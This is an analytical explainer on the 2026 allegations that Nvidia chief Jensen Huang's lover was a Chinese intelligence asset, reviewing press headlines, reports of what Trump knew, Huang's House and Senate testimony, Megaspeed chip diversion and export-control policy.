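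The Irish Times (2026) published an editorial on 11 November, two days before the leaders met in Dublin, under the headline "chips are down for the company boss". Its summary was that "Jensen Huang's affair has raised awkward questions". This reading depends least on the US intelligence assessment. Huang had admitted to an affair and Nvidia's board had opened an inquiry, so he had awkward questions to answer whether or not Alice Huang was a Chinese agent.

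### How the headlines worded the allegation

Only one of nine European headlines about the affair published between 30 October and 17 November called Alice Huang a spy without qualification. Seven of the nine are in German, so they are a poor guide to the rest of Europe, and headlines cannot show whether other Europeans defended Huang or doubted the American account.

The original New York Times headline, preserved in Slashdot's repost *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), presented the plot as somebody's judgement with the words "seen as". The next day Euronews wrote that China had rejected a "report" of a spy plot. Rhein-Zeitung's *Chip-Riese* (2026), published on the evening of Huang's admission, was more careful still. Its headline said that Nvidia was examining reports of foreign espionage against its chief, and its introduction said that, according to the media,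 US authorities suspected Chinese intelligence of having recruited the woman.

The exception was the Walsroder Zeitung, a local newspaper in Lower Saxony, which at about the same time ran the headline *Chinas Spionin bringt sein KI-Königreich ins Wanken* ("China's spy is shaking his AI kingdom"). The article's summary describes Huang's email to his staff as an unusually personal confession. But Huang had confessed to being unfaithful, not to having an affair with a spy, so his email does not support the headline.

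The wording varied even within Euronews. On 12 November its *Nvidia-Chef Jensen Huang wegen Affäre mit mutmaßlicher Spionin untersucht* (2026) used "mutmaßlich", the usual German word for "alleged". A day later its *China warnt USA vor Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) dropped that word and put "Spionin", a female spy, in quotation marks, which can mean that the writer doubts the word or only that someone else used it. The English version was clearer because it called her a "suspected spy".

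The rest of that German headline is more misleading, because it states as fact that the "spy's" firm was receiving banned Nvidia chips. The firm, Megaspeed, denies breaking the law and says Alice Huang has left. "Banned" is also ambiguous, because until November 2026 sellers generally did not need a US licence to ship such chips to South-East Asia. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that investigators had already proved both the spying and the smuggling.

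## What Trump, the FBI and Congress did

The New York Times has reported that US officials warned President Trump about Alice Huang months before the public learned of their suspicions. Trump first said he had heard about it only recently, then said somebody might have mentioned it, and later refused to say. Congress questioned Jensen Huang under oath twice in the first week of December, and he gave his most detailed account so far of his dealings with her.

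### What Trump is said to have known

The Times reported that officials briefed Trump on Alice Huang and her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive in about late 2025, and that nobody acted on it at the time (relayed by Mesa, 2026, in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*). It also reported that Trump received intelligence about the alleged romance in May 2026, before he flew to Beijing (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*). Later in November, people with knowledge of US intelligence told the newspaper that Trump had received at least two warnings that she was reporting to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) relays that report from the Daily Beast.

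In mid-November a second outlet, Zeteo, cited its own insiders, who said Trump had known of the warnings and dismissed them, as Raw Story's *'The president knew'* (2026) recounts. All these sources are anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

On 9 November Trump told reporters that he had learned of the allegations "not too long ago". Asked whether he had known during the May trip, he said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." He was less definite about whether he had seen an intelligence memo on Alice Huang: "It could have been mentioned. Certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on ..." Presidents hear a great deal of intelligence, so he may have forgotten, but if so, his denial is weak evidence that he didn't know in May. Two weeks later, minutes before Huang's reinstatement, he repeatedly declined to tell a PBS reporter whether officials had briefed him, according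 to Raw Story's *Trump clams up on what he knew about Nvidia spy scandal* (2026).

### Why nobody acted

The classified memo that Rubio oversaw went to a small group of senior officials before Trump's visit to China on 12–15 May. The original list of executives for the trip did not include Huang, and the Times reported that it was unclear whether the memo was the reason. Trump then telephoned Huang and invited him to join. If Huang had been left out because of the memo, Trump undid a security precaution, perhaps unknowingly. It is unclear whether Huang joined the China trip planned for November. He held no post at Nvidia between 12 and 23 November.

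The administration also approved the H200 sales, and on 8 October 2026 Trump gave Huang the National Medal of Science. Three weeks later the Times published its story about the alleged plot.

US agencies had reportedly monitored Alice Huang's communications for at least a year. At some point officials asked to "unmask" an American in the intercepts, meaning to learn a name that intelligence reports normally conceal, and the American turned out to be Jensen Huang. There could be a respectable reason why nobody warned him, since the agencies could have lost a source of information by doing so. Mattis, the former CIA analyst, told Newsweek that there was a difference between knowing something and having something "really actionable". This does less to explain why the president took Jensen Huang to Beijing.

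Democrats suspect that money played a part. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, pointed to the $25 million Nvidia had committed to Trump's White House ballroom. Nvidia became a contributor in October 2025, weeks before Trump approved the H200 sales. But Mesa notes that the available reporting does not establish whether Trump's briefing came before the donation, or whether the donation influenced any decision. Huang testified that the donation and the H200 approval were unrelated.

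### Trump's defence of Huang, and the FBI

Trump defended Huang from the day Huang admitted to an affair. On 8 November he called Huang an "honorable guy" and said he did not think he should have acted sooner on the intelligence. The next day Trump said he had just spoken to Huang, who had assured him that he had "absolutely no idea" she was a spy. "And I really believe him," Trump added.

In the same exchange Trump brought up the FBI, saying, "I know the FBI's looking into it in terms of something else ..." The remark suggests that the FBI had an inquiry of some kind but doesn't show what it was about. It could be the criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which the FBI might well be assisting as part of the Justice Department, or a counterintelligence inquiry into Alice Huang. The remark is not evidence that Jensen Huang was a suspect.

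A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This is the best evidence in Huang's favour from the government, but the official was unnamed and the statement did not cover Megaspeed or Alice Huang. The same day, Trump posted that the federal investigation into Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing "important" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Because the Justice Department answers to Trump, his public hopes for a short inquiry make it harder for the department to convince sceptics if it clears Huang.

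### The House interview

On 1 December the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session. Only the two chairmen, the senior Democrats and some staff were to attend. Stanciuc said Huang had agreed to this format. The House Intelligence Committee had withdrawn the day before. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said it would handle the classified side and question Huang separately. "I don't buy it," said Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on Foreign Affairs, who wanted the information made public.

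Crawford's withdrawal limited what the interview could settle. A classified session would have been the natural place to question Huang about intercepts or surveillance records. The public record of the interview consists largely of Huang's account and lawmakers saying they didn't believe it.

CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports that Huang began by denying that he had given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information. He told the lawmakers that he had not believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He also said that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found nothing to support the claims that chips had been diverted.

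Brian Mast, one of the two Republican chairmen, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the risks, and the other, John Moolenaar, said Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Three days later, the chairmen released the transcript and said Huang had answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026)).

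That is about one for every page of the transcript, but the total is hard to interpret without the questions. In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee criticizes Huang for not knowing, among other things, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries. The chief executive of a company with more than $100 billion in quarterly sales might well not know those details offhand, although he had had weeks to look them up.

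Some of the other gaps are harder to excuse. Huang said he had held a US security clearance at various times, but did not recall whether he had one now, what level it was or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held it. The committee says clearance holders are required to disclose them. The government should have its own records, so investigators need not rely on his memory.

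Moolenaar asked Huang whether he had really been unaware that China's Ministry of State Security was interested in Nvidia's technology. "Not that I recall, sir," Huang replied, as quoted in The Hitavada's *“I do not recall”, “I don’t know” Huang’s reply to probe panels* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), "I of course know that China, along with every other global power," wants the most sophisticated AI chips. Anyone who knew that China wanted the chips could have guessed that its spies were trying to get them, though the two are not quite the same. The two answers support the chairmen's complaint better than their count does.

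### What the House interview added about Alice Huang

The most important new fact is that Huang said he believed he had fallen asleep in a room with Alice Huang while his devices were there, in Shanghai in 2024, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He said this when the questioners asked whether it had ever happened, after first saying that he did not believe she had ever had unmonitored access to the devices.

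On the evening of the interview, the committee announced that she "had unmonitored access" to a smartphone and a computer containing sensitive Nvidia information. In its 4 December release, it wrote only that she "could have had access". The later wording fits the testimony better, because Huang described an opportunity and nobody has publicly shown that she touched either device. The night in Shanghai also came before her earliest reported contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, in early 2025.

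A forensic examination could reveal more if Huang still has the devices, though it would not necessarily detect someone who had only read the screen. It also might not recover his messages, which he testified that he routinely deletes. He could not recall whether he had deleted messages with Trump.

Huang said his communication with Alice Huang had been "sporadic" from late 2023 until it stopped a few months before the interview. He said she never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press Trump for sales of the H200 or Blackwell chips, and never asked what he and the president had discussed. He believed she was married but said he knew little about her husband, who reportedly has significant ties to the Chinese government.

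These denials are sworn and specific, so documents or intercepts could contradict them. So far they rest only on the word of Huang, who had already concealed the relationship once. If true, they weaken the theory that China used her to steer American policy, but she could still have passed on remarks he did not consider sensitive.

Huang also told the House how the government came to vouch for him before his reinstatement. He said Vice President JD Vance had telephoned him and offered to have officials assure the board that his return would not be a national security risk and that he had done nothing unlawful. Huang, who stood to benefit, said he had passed the offer on. Trump had said that the directors asked for an assurance, which could also be true.

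### The Senate hearing

Huang had declined to appear at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026). On 3 December he testified publicly for the first time since the affair came out, appearing before the same committee for about three hours.

The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, presented the hearing as a search for facts and "not a witch hunt". He argued that companies and individuals were evading the export controls through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, and that Congress needed to know whether it could trust Nvidia without constant supervision. "Your moral failings are your own," he told Huang. "Whether you jeopardize national security is a matter for this body." Scott also demanded that Nvidia preserve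 every relevant record, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, was much harsher. She accused Huang of lying about the Chinese military's access to his chips, about smuggling, about Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware and about the affair. She said he had lied to make billions from sales to front companies for China, and that the Trump administration had let him. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) gives her statement at length.

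Some of Warren's accusations are stronger than others. Huang had clearly left out the affair in October, when he called his dealings with Alice Huang normal. His 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" now looks wrong, but to call it a lie, Warren would have to show that he knew it was false when he made it. She also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, but she did not separate lawful sales from unlawful ones, and the US government had permitted many of Nvidia's sales there.

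### The relationship

Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, got the dates. Huang testified that the affair ran from late 2024 to about early 2026. It therefore covered the months in which Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Singapore detained Alice Huang, and Nvidia assured Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. The affair cannot explain how Megaspeed became a customer, because the company began buying chips in 2023.

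Huang also confirmed that Alice Huang had telephoned him while the Singapore authorities were holding her. "She wondered why she was being held," he said. Until then the public knew only that Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had called the Bureau of Industry and Security about the detention. Huang's answer shows that she could reach him directly while she was detained, but not that he told Teter to make the call.

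Van Hollen then raised a report in The Information that she had told colleagues and customers she could always get Nvidia chips because of her relationships at the company. "It's her boasting and it's just not true," Huang said, adding that Nvidia's business team had managed the account throughout. Sales records and internal emails could show whether that is true. Asked whether he still considered the dealings "normal", Huang answered only that he had not disclosed the sexual relationship.

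Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether Huang had misled the board. Huang replied that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors or anyone else at Nvidia, and that the board had not asked him directly until recently. His answer is consistent with Bloomberg's report that colleagues had asked him from late 2025 and that he had denied being unfaithful. Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe a word he said. Huang's account makes the directors look incurious, and Ricketts wanted the committee to subpoena them.

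Jensen Huang otherwise repeated his earlier account of Alice Huang, saying that he had not thought she was a spy and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, which warns someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. The agencies can easily check the second point, and he would be unwise to invent it under oath. It supports his claim of ignorance but has no bearing on whether the assessment that she was a Chinese agent is correct.

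### Megaspeed and smuggling

Scott opened the questioning by asking whether chips were being smuggled, through Megaspeed or anyone else. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said. On Tuesday he had told the House only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Prosecutors had already brought several smuggling cases, so the admission added little about what was happening to the chips, but it ended Huang's dispute with prosecutors over whether chips were being diverted.

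Huang was more careful about his own company. In his written statement he said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. This could be true even if a customer had diverted thousands of chips, provided Nvidia had not suspected it. On Megaspeed he wrote, in the past tense, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions and promised to investigate.

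In October Huang had said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. He now said that Nvidia's staff had compared the inventory in the data centres with the company's shipments and found no evidence to substantiate the claims. But when Van Hollen asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said, "We are learning about the affiliates through media reports, just as you are." That answer weakens Nvidia's earlier assurances, because the company cannot have ruled out diversion by companies it did not know about (Decoding Fox News).

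Huang had told the House that he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. This fits his claim that other people ran the account, but it is surprising that nobody told him why Nvidia had dropped its largest buyer in South-East Asia. He repeatedly referred questions about compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government to Teter, whom the lawmakers questioned behind closed doors the next day.

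### Export controls

On policy, both sides mostly restated long-held positions. Huang argued that the world's AI should run on American technology, that Americans should get the best chips first, and that Nvidia should be free to sell older generations abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his support for selling to China "totally unacceptable" and blamed his mistakes on arrogance. According to the committee's index of the transcript, Huang had gone further in the House interview, saying it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China. Current policy is still to deny those sales by default.

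Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia monitored companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who might have links to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang said of the end users. He called identifying them "a real problem for the world, for us". The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access is meant to close the gap he described. His answer suggests that a promise by Nvidia to know its direct customers would not be enough.

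Huang offered new safeguards. Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of its chips. Location checks could make diversion harder to hide, though Huang said not every customer or country would accept the system. The company has also created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. This gives Huang a closer view of security, but it also puts the security chief under the man whose conduct helped prompt the change.

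### Who defended him

Few people at the hearing defended Huang. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, spent about half of his six minutes praising him, according to Decoding Fox News. The outlet's edited transcript leaves out senators who let Huang speak at length, so it probably makes the hearing look more hostile than it was. Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had made clear that the company complied with the export controls.

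Outside the room, critics disagreed about how much to blame Jensen Huang. Stanciuc reports that Michael McCaul, the Republican former chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage". That goes well beyond the intelligence assessment as newspapers have reported it, which concerns Alice Huang. Jensen Huang has denied under oath that he gave her anything sensitive. Mattis thought that even in the worst case Jensen Huang had not knowingly acted as an agent. He suspected a substantial effort to shape Huang's understanding of China, intended to change the advice he gave in Washington. If Mattis is right, Huang could have been useful to Beijing even if he told the truth about everything he knew.

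### What followed

Shortly before the House committees released the transcript on 4 December, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was delaying its quarterly filing. The company's investigation into Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its control over financial reporting, NPR reports. A material weakness is a gap in a company's checks that could let a significant error into its accounts. It does not mean that the accounts are wrong or that anyone spied. The disclosure was the first public result of the inquiry and came 11 days after the board reinstated Huang.

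The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department controls the export licences and ran the first Megaspeed investigation, so he could answer questions that Huang could not, such as why that investigation stalled.

The hearings had not produced a law by 4 December, when Mast and Moolenaar were still urging Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. The Commerce Department, acting without Congress, had issued the November rule on remote access and blacklisted Megaspeed before Huang testified. Scott wants to add export-control bills from Republican senators Dave McCormick, Jim Banks and Ricketts to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Sponsors like to attach measures to it because Congress passes it almost every year. Warren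 said similar provisions had dropped out of the previous year's bill after Huang lobbied against them. Scott told Huang he hoped for his "full throated" support this time.
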